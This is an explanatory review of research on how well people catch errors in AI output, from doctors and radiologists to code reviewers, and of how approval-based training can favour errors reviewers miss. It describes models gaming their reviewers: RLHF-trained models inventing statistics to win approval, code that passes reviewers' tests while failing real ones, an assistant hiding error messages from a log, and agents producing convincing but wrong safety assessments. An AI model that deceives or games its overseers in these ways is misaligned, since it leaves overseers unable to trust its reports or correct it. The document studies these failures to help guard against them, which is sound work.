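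The raters caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism, but with only 9 errors of one kind and 17 of the other, the particular errors chosen could easily explain the difference. They also missed 71% of the smallest errors and 45% of the largest. This finding is more interesting, because there had been little evidence from outside the laboratory that people miss errors close to the truth. Part of the reason may be that teaching quality is a matter of opinion. The raters' own scores agreed only modestly before they saw the AI's. A rater who scored a video one point above the consensus would see a planted score two points above the consensus as only one point off.

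The raters rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of those shown beside a planted error and 17% of those shown beside a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad AI output without changing their ratings. But a rater whose own score was already right should reject the AI's wrong score and change nothing, so a low revision rate isn't a failure in itself.

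More importantly, the raters rarely adopted the planted errors, although they let most of them pass without objecting. Only 17% of their revisions beside planted errors moved towards the wrong score, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Settling on a score before seeing the AI's probably helped, but it may also have limited what they gained from the AI when it was right. On the unaltered scores, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, and some of that improvement could come from seeing the videos' scores a second time.

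### Doctors editing AI drafts

People who edit an AI's draft usually haven't written their own version first. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. The doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

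In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained planted errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five caught the draft that missed ketoacidosis. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses, so a doctor had to notice that the diagnosis was missing.

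Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft's substance. The doctors' opinions weren't much of a guide either, since 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

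Biro and colleagues suggest the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That could be a reaction to machines in particular, but the low-prevalence effect would produce the same result with drafts from a reliable colleague. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the doctors never saw a draft they believed a person had written. They also didn't answer the messages without a draft, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

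### What would show automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard evidence against them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. To demonstrate automation bias in a strict sense, an experimenter has to show that people catch the same error less often because a machine proposed it. People often use the term more loosely for any error that a person accepts from a machine, including some that the person would have missed whoever made them.

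Suppose that doctors diagnose one difficult case under four conditions, with these invented results:

| Advice the doctors receive | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Correct, from an AI | 80% |
| None | 65% |
| Wrong, from a colleague | 42% |
| Wrong, from an AI | 40% |

Doctors given correct AI advice and doctors given wrong AI advice differ by 40 percentage points, but 15 of those points are the benefit of correct advice over no advice. The harm from wrong advice is the other 25 points, the gap between doctors given wrong AI advice and doctors given none. Only the 2 points between the last two rows are due to the advice coming from a machine.

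Much of the best-known evidence comes from the first of these comparisons, between correct and wrong AI advice. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

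| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong, but almost none when it was right. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy with a good AI system might therefore conclude that junior staff were as safe as senior staff. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the AI system was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nobody's health depended on the answers.

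Training doesn't reliably prevent people from missing errors in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

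The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was nearly 30 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was presumably larger.

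Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap could be the benefit of good advice. There is little doubt about the general pattern, though. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. In those studies, incorrect advice often lowered performance, and experts were less likely to follow it.

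### With and without the machine

Two experiments came closer to measuring the harm by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, 2025). Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. These were the system's own mistakes, not planted ones, so they should resemble the mistakes radiologists see in practice.

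Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the spots the AI wrongly marked. With the AI's marks, this fell to 7 of 30. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the very experienced group stayed at 19. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a reviewer who notices a machine's error can still choose to accept it.

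The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. An employer might well accept more false alarms in return. A study of only the AI's mistakes would not show this benefit.

In the other experiment, which Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because the study was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors. If the result holds, people are especially poor at catching an AI's omissions, which are already hard to notice.

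In both experiments, however, a colleague's marks might have had the same effect as the machine's.

### The same error under two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when they believe it came from an AI system. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was wrong in two cases. All the doctors received the same advice, created by human experts, but some read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

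Wrong advice greatly reduced the accuracy of both groups, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Some of them might have been wrong without any advice, which the experiment didn't test. But comparing the labels is the right way to test whether doctors defer more to machines, and here they deferred to advice regardless of its label.

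The label could still have had a small effect. Diagnoses were slightly better with the human label, though not significantly (p = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the others), and each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice. Doctors in that study made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. They may have been more willing to follow an AI, in which case they might also have followed its mistakes, but the follow-up included no wrong advice to test this.

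The radiologists in the first experiment rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. So people who say they distrust AI may still rely on it. Gaube and colleagues also found that doctors were less confident when they had relied on wrong advice, as were people who missed the error in the Moses question.

Experiments with computer code also give little sign that people review AI output more leniently. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to study people reviewing four short files of Python code. The experimenters planted faults in code that people had written before October 2021, when AI coding assistants were not yet widely used. They labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI, varying which reviewers saw the label on each passage. The label led reviewers to spend more time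 on the code but did not change how closely they scrutinized it.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The experimenters varied whether the supposed author had used AI and whether that author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Saying that the author had used AI did not bias the reviewers' ratings, but the author's seniority did. These ratings may not reflect how many bugs the reviewers found.

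An AI label can even lower people's ratings of academic prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which people rated identical passages more favourably when they were labelled as human-written, including when the label was false. But harsher ratings don't necessarily mean closer reading, as the radiologists' low opinion of AI advice showed.

On balance, there is good evidence that wrong AI output misleads people and little evidence that an "AI" label makes them more gullible. But a label is only one way AI output differs from a person's work. An AI assistant may be right hundreds of times in a row, produce more than anyone has time to read, and explain its mistakes as smoothly as its correct answers. None of the label experiments reproduced all of these conditions. There is still limited evidence on how reviewers approve human and AI code changes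 differently, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review code.

### Length, grammar and confident wording

Sánchez suspects that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely but found no study of doctors that tested this directly. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people rated chatbot answers.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had a language model write answers with deliberate flaws. Some contained factual errors, while others were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts and AI judges compared the answers in pairs. The answers with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

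The raters may have noticed the errors and preferred the faulty answers anyway. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation may reasonably prefer a long answer with one wrong date to a single correct sentence. Wu and Aji therefore had the raters judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Raters who had noticed the errors should then have given the faulty answers lower accuracy ratings. Separate ratings made the AI judges considerably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' assessments, so the crowd workers had probably missed many of the errors.

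For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowd workers to mark the errors in each answer. The crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than expert checkers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. This is closer to a detection experiment than a study that collects only overall scores, but it doesn't show whether the assertive tone made workers less able to recognize errors or only less willing to mark them.

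The models in both studies are several generations old, but later work supports the main point. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

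Longer answers seem to have made people more willing to accept them, whether or not they were right, while honest expressions of doubt made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is therefore a problem mainly when a model uses it for everything. If the model sounded confident only when it was likely to be right, its tone would help readers decide what to check.

Grammar probably matters less than it did in 2023, because current models seldom make grammatical mistakes. Readers therefore lose a clue they can use with human work, where someone who writes carelessly may well be careless about facts too. An AI system's prose is usually just as grammatical when its facts are wrong.

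## Why might training on human approval favour the errors people miss?

Training on human approval rewards an answer with an unnoticed error as much as a correct one. It should therefore remove the errors people notice faster than the ones they miss, so the missed ones make up a growing share of the errors that remain. The model would make more errors overall only if people approved some wrong answers more readily than correct ones, or if the model learned new ways of seeming right.

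### The argument in steps

The basic argument has four premises:

1. A model makes more than one kind of error.
2. Reviewers approve some kinds more often than others.
3. Training makes a kind of output more common or rarer depending on how often reviewers approve it.
4. The model can make fewer errors of one kind without making equally fewer of the others.

If all four are true, training shifts the mix of errors towards the kinds that reviewers approve.

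The experiments on manuscripts and code support the second premise, since reviewers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. Lapses of attention that affected every kind equally would not change the mix of errors. The third premise requires the reward model to reproduce the reviewers' blind spots. It learns from many people's ratings, so it can average out individual lapses, but not mistakes that most reviewers share.

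To see how fast the mix changes, we can treat training as repeated rounds of selection. In each round, the model produces outputs and reviewers approve some of them. The next version of the model then produces each kind of output as often as it appeared among the approved ones:

new share = old share × approval rate ÷ overall approval rate

The overall approval rate is the average across all outputs, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 100%. A kind of output becomes more common if its approval rate is above this average. The average cancels out when we compare two kinds, so each round multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their approval rates.

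Real approval training adjusts the model gradually instead of keeping or discarding whole outputs, but Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found that the two are closely connected. They analysed a process in which people pick their favourite from several outputs and developers retrain the model on the picks. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, each output's probability changes by a formula like the one above, with an exponential function of its reward in place of the approval rate. Repeating this for *t* rounds gives the same result as the standard mathematical version of RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for departing from the original model, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty. The proof assumes that a model can match any mix of outputs exactly, which real models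 only approximate.

### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, and reviewers always approve them. Another 20% contain easily noticed errors, which reviewers approve 30% of the time. The last 20% contain hard-to-notice errors, which they approve 90% of the time.

Out of 100 outputs, reviewers approve 84: 60 correct ones, 6 with easily noticed errors and 18 with hard-to-notice errors. After one round, the share of outputs with hard-to-notice errors is therefore 18/84, or 21.4%.

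| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Easily noticed errors | 20% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Hard-to-notice errors | 20% | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| All errors | 40% | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| Hard-to-notice errors as a share of all errors | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong approval rate | 60% | 75% | 84% |

The model now makes errors in 23% of its outputs, down from 40%, but all of the improvement comes from easily noticed errors. The others are about as common as before.

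The wrong approval rate has risen from 60% to 84%, although the reviewers are as good at spotting each kind of error as they were at the start. Someone who had tested them on the original model's errors would expect them to catch 40% of the new model's errors, but they would catch only 16%. A planted-error test has the same weakness if the planted errors resemble those of an earlier model.

Reviewers still approve fewer wrong outputs in total, down from 24 per 100 at the start to about 19 after two rounds. An approval has therefore become a better sign that an output is correct, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors.

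### When correct answers lose ground

If selection continued in this example, it would eventually remove nearly all errors, because the reviewers approve every correct answer and no error can have a higher approval rate. But real reviewers don't approve every correct answer, because some are hedged, hard to follow or unwelcome. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing ratings in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

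Suppose, then, that reviewers approve only 85% of correct answers, and everything else stays the same.

| | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 68% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 48.9% |
| Easily noticed errors | 20% | 8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard-to-notice errors | 20% | 24% | 28.1% | 37.1% | 51.1% |
| Overall approval rate | 75% | 81.8% | 85.8% | 86.9% | 87.6% |

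The ratio of hard-to-notice errors to correct answers now grows by a factor of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, in every round. This does no visible harm at first, because both become more common as easily noticed errors disappear. After the third round, hardly any easily noticed errors remain, and correct answers start to become rarer. After 20 rounds, more than half of the outputs are wrong.

The approval rate rises the whole time, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see steady progress. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes this pattern as overoptimisation, in which the measured score keeps rising while true quality improves and then declines. Not every flawed score produces this pattern. If reviewers overrated every output by the same amount, they would still rank the outputs correctly, and selecting the highest-rated ones would do no harm.

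In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model training as natural selection and derive a general condition for it to work. Correct outputs become more common as long as the checker approves them at a higher rate than wrong ones. Reviewers easily meet this condition at the start of the example, when they approve 85% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. But the paper's main analysis gives all wrong outputs the same approval rate. In the example, the rate for wrong outputs rises as the mix of errors changes, reaching 84% after two rounds and 88% after three. Reviewers can therefore meet the condition when training begins and fail it later, without getting any worse at reviewing.

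*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses one kind of unwelcome answer, a true answer that contradicts a false belief the user has expressed. Training makes agreement with the user more common if the original model's agreeing answers tend to receive higher rewards than its other answers. The share formula gives the same condition for any kind of output.

### Filtering and invention

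The worked examples start with three kinds of output, and selection adds no new ones. They show training filtering out the errors that reviewers notice. A stronger claim is that training produces ways of seeming right that the original model rarely or never used.

Filtering requires only that the original model already makes errors that reviewers tend to miss, and that reviewers approve these more often than other errors. The model needs no skill at persuasion and no information about its reviewers. The same effect can occur without training, when someone generates ten answers and keeps the one that looks best. Zhou (2026) found it in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where an AI judge selected the answers.

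Invention requires the model to produce the new behaviour by chance during training, reviewers to reward it, and the model to learn to repeat it on other tasks. Rad and colleagues point out that selection can't create a kind of output whose starting share is zero. But as Wahi notes, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so invention depends on whether the behaviour is likely enough to turn up. A model might also develop the behaviour gradually, if reviewers preferred a slightly more convincing version each time. Filtering and invention therefore differ in degree, but the difference matters in practice. Developers could find the errors that filtering will leave behind by examining the original model's outputs closely, whereas invention could produce errors that nobody had seen before.

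Wen and colleagues measured a rise in human reviewers' wrong approval rate after the model was trained, but a rise like this doesn't show which of the two happened. In the first worked example, filtering alone raised the rate by 24 percentage points.

When a program does the checking, researchers can compare its verdicts with the truth throughout training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code. Some earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, which let many wrong programs through. Others had to pass a different set of about a hundred tests per task.

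Over 400 steps of training on the weak tests, the share of programs that were wrong but passed stayed flat in two families of models and fell in the third. It should have risen if the models had been learning to exploit the tests. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. A flat share is roughly what we would expect from filtering, since hard-to-notice errors also barely changed in the first worked example.

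The harm was also small. On new tasks graded with the larger set of tests, the main group of models trained on weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the others, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The weak tests mattered less than they had seemed to, because only about half of the suspect programs they rewarded were wrong.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw much larger effects when they designed the checker's mistakes themselves. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about the 50th training step it was approving nearly every wrong answer, although its rules hadn't changed. The models improved up to a point and then stalled, because a checker that approves everything gives a model nothing to learn from.

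Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy again stalled below its usual level. When it was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. After testing many short phrases, Egashira and colleagues concluded that the result depended mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Rare behaviours that tended to accompany wrong answers usually disappeared.

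Both studies suggest that training mostly amplifies what a model already does. That eases the worry that training will lead models to invent new behaviour, but amplifying an existing habit was enough to ruin the models' arithmetic. The experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable model could discover.

### Reviewers who see only part of the situation

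Reviewers may also miss an error because they can't see the evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an AI assistant that installs software while a reviewer sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If an installation then fails, the log doesn't show it, and the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software. A reviewer who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate this log above one with an error message, so training will favour hiding errors.

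Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. It compares the true value of the assistant's behaviour with its apparent value, which is the value a reviewer would expect from what they see and believe. In some situations the apparent value is too high, and the average excess is the overestimation. In others it is too low, and the average shortfall is the underestimation. It follows that:

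average apparent value − average true value = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 points but looks worth 8 to reviewers, while another is worth 7 but looks worth 9. With unlimited ratings, approval training would settle on the second. The left side of the equation would then rise from −2 to 2, so the right side would have to rise too, meaning that reviewers would overestimate the assistant more, underestimate it less, or both.

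Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation", though it doesn't require the assistant to intend any deception. They call it "overjustification" when the assistant reduces people's underestimation of its work at the expense of the work itself. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did its job. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

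The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what reviewers see, and that reviewers tend to prefer whatever looks better to them. It gives no estimate of how large the harm will be. The problem would disappear if reviewers reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves in general, which hardly any do, because they would then know how often a log that shows no errors hides a failure.

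Developers could try to correct for what reviewers can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in simulations of four simple cases, where they gave the training procedure an exact description of the reviewer's beliefs. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while the corrected version produced it in three cases, once by luck. Even an exact description may not be enough. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, developers can't learn from any number of ratings how much the reviewer would mind its use.

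Someone who has the whole text but takes in only part of it may be in a similar position. The two situations are most alike when the text omits something, and the reader has to guess what the missing information would have shown.

### AI-generated alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the argument to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, where a missed error could be catastrophic. One plan for keeping very advanced AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, including judging whether the next, more capable model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to sabotage it.

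Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge poorly, such as deciding how much a model's honesty in a test reveals about its behaviour after release. If developers train agents on human approval for such tasks, the agents' remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research is optimised for it more strongly.

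Their other reasons would apply even without approval training. Agents may make errors unlike those humans make, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them. For instance, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model. Agents could also produce more research than people have time to check, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, so ten studies by them may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Suppose each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten.

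In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Here, the first sign of one might be the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. Unfamiliar errors might also be easier to notice than familiar ones, just as people notice the mistake more readily when a question puts Nixon on the ark than when it puts Moses there. But this would help little with errors that reviewers never think to look for, such as a revealing file name.

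### Being right may be the easiest way to win approval

A correct answer will pass any fair check, but a wrong one will pass only if the reviewer's checks miss the error. If reviewers approve correct answers more often than even the most convincing errors, enough selection will make every kind of error rare. Learning to reason well also helps a model with many tasks, whereas a trick may work on only a few. The share formula leaves out this advantage because it treats each kind of output separately. However, some ways of seeming right, such as sounding confident, also work on almost every task.

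This is a good objection for tasks the model can usually do, but a weaker one for hard tasks. Suppose only 5% of the outputs are correct, 55% contain easily noticed errors and 40% contain hard-to-notice ones, with the same approval rates as in the first example. After two rounds, about 12% are correct and 77% contain hard-to-notice errors. Correct answers are still a small minority, even though reviewers approved all of them, because so few of the outputs were correct at the start.

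Zhou also points out that the gap between a model's approval rate and its accuracy can never exceed the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time can seem at most 5 percentage points more accurate than it is. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks where the model often fails, which people may well also find hard to check.

### Limits on how far training moves a model

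Developers can limit the drift towards convincing errors by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour, or by mixing some of its original outputs into each round of training. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in original outputs limits how far the model moves from where it started, while still raising its average reward.

If half of the training data in every round of the second worked example comes from the original model, the shares settle at about 65% correct answers, 12% easily noticed errors and 23% hard-to-notice errors. The hard-to-notice errors never become dominant, but accuracy stays below the 71% reached after three rounds of unrestricted selection. Stopping unrestricted selection at that point would be better, but the developers would need some measure of accuracy besides approval to know when to stop.

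Distance from the original model is also a poor measure of the danger. Wahi shows that this distance can limit the gap between score and quality, but that a small change can still do a lot of harm if it concentrates on a flaw close to where the model began. Filtering needs only a small change because hard-to-notice errors are already common in the original outputs. A penalty on distance should work better against invention, since the model has to move much further to make a very rare behaviour common.

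### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace human approval with a program that compares a mathematical answer with a key or runs code against a set of tests. A confident explanation doesn't affect the result. But these programs also miss errors, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) found in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of rewards based on such checks. In one study, an automated attacker took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, and for 28.5% of them found a solution that was known to be wrong but still passed. Even software that checks mathematical proofs can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the problem its author had in mind.

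The pattern of a program's mistakes matters more than their number, as with human reviewers. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mistakes that make training stall or collapse are those a model can learn to trigger.

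Programs do have the advantage that developers can repair them. Once someone adds a missing test, it applies to every later output, but reviewers who are told about an error they missed may still miss the next one.

Many important tasks, however, have no answer key, including most of the judgements in a safety assessment. Developers may hope that a model trained on checkable tasks will carry its good habits over to these, but Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this where people can't recognise a good answer. They suggest studying the question on problems that experts can judge but other people can't, so that the experts' verdicts show whether the habits carried over.

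## Has approval training been shown to produce errors that people miss?

Yes, but only under conditions that make such errors more likely. In the best-known experiment, approval training made wrong answers far more convincing to human reviewers, but in two of its three settings the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. Researchers have since trained models against AI judges instead of people, and several of the judges came to approve nearly every wrong answer. A commercial chatbot also got worse after an update that added users' ratings to its training. None of this evidence shows how large the effect is when developers train a capable model on careful human ratings.

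### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training would unintentionally make a model better at misleading people. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could check reviewers' verdicts.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

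Both models were small, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first taught the models by example to produce arguments and programs, and then ran approval training with three reward signals:

- For reading, one reward model had learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments of this kind.
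- A more general reward model, also for reading, had learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers.
- For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, reviewers had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest of the supplied tests.

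This substitute for human ratings of programs was fairly realistic. Its correlation with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63).

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly, especially if they agreed with whatever the model argued. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, could see the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience, selected from 20, reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict they were sure of and $1 for a wrong one they were sure of. No reviewer knew whether an output came from the model before or after approval training.

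### More approval without more correct answers

Reviewers approved more of the trained models' outputs in every setting, but the outputs were hardly ever more correct than before.

| Setting | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Wrong approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
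| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The wrong approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by the trained model failing on different questions. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance after the model was trained.

In the Chatbot Arena setting, reviewers appear to have become both readier to approve answers and worse at telling right from wrong. About half of the model's answers were correct both before and after training. The figures in the table then imply that reviewers approved about 65% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones before training, and about 74% and 70% after it. Their sensitivity almost disappeared, with d′ falling from roughly 0.5 to 0.1.

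The reviewers seem to have tried just as hard with the trained model. Those in the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Individual error rates rose for most reviewers (71% in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

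### How the errors changed

In the reading task, the original model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model still invented evidence, but that evidence was more relevant. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the reviewer cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, and their logical flaws were harder to spot.

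Reviewers typically wrote three to five tests for a program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, whereas the original model's tended to fail the first one. This could happen even when the trained model's program was worse. On one problem, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the supplied tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

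The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on testing. Many reviewers began by looking for code likely to break on unusual inputs, such as a line that could read past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of these mistakes.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. The simpler explanation is filtering, in which training removes the errors that get noticed and leaves the rest. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the reviewers also wrote easy tests, so programs that passed one set would often pass the other. Similarly, a model that had learned to avoid obvious mistakes would seem to be evading the check that reviewers favoured.

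As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval and had people review the results for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while the wrong approval rate rose much less than under approval-based rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were to blame, not training in general. On the reading task, however, the control rewarded only the choice of answer, not the quality of the arguments. Reviewers found the arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure. The control therefore didn't test what happens when a model learns both to argue well and to be right.

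The changed errors were also hard to detect with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when triggered, and their probe spotted that code almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing with the approval-trained model.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result came from mistakes in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B, so they grew suspicious and examined the code.

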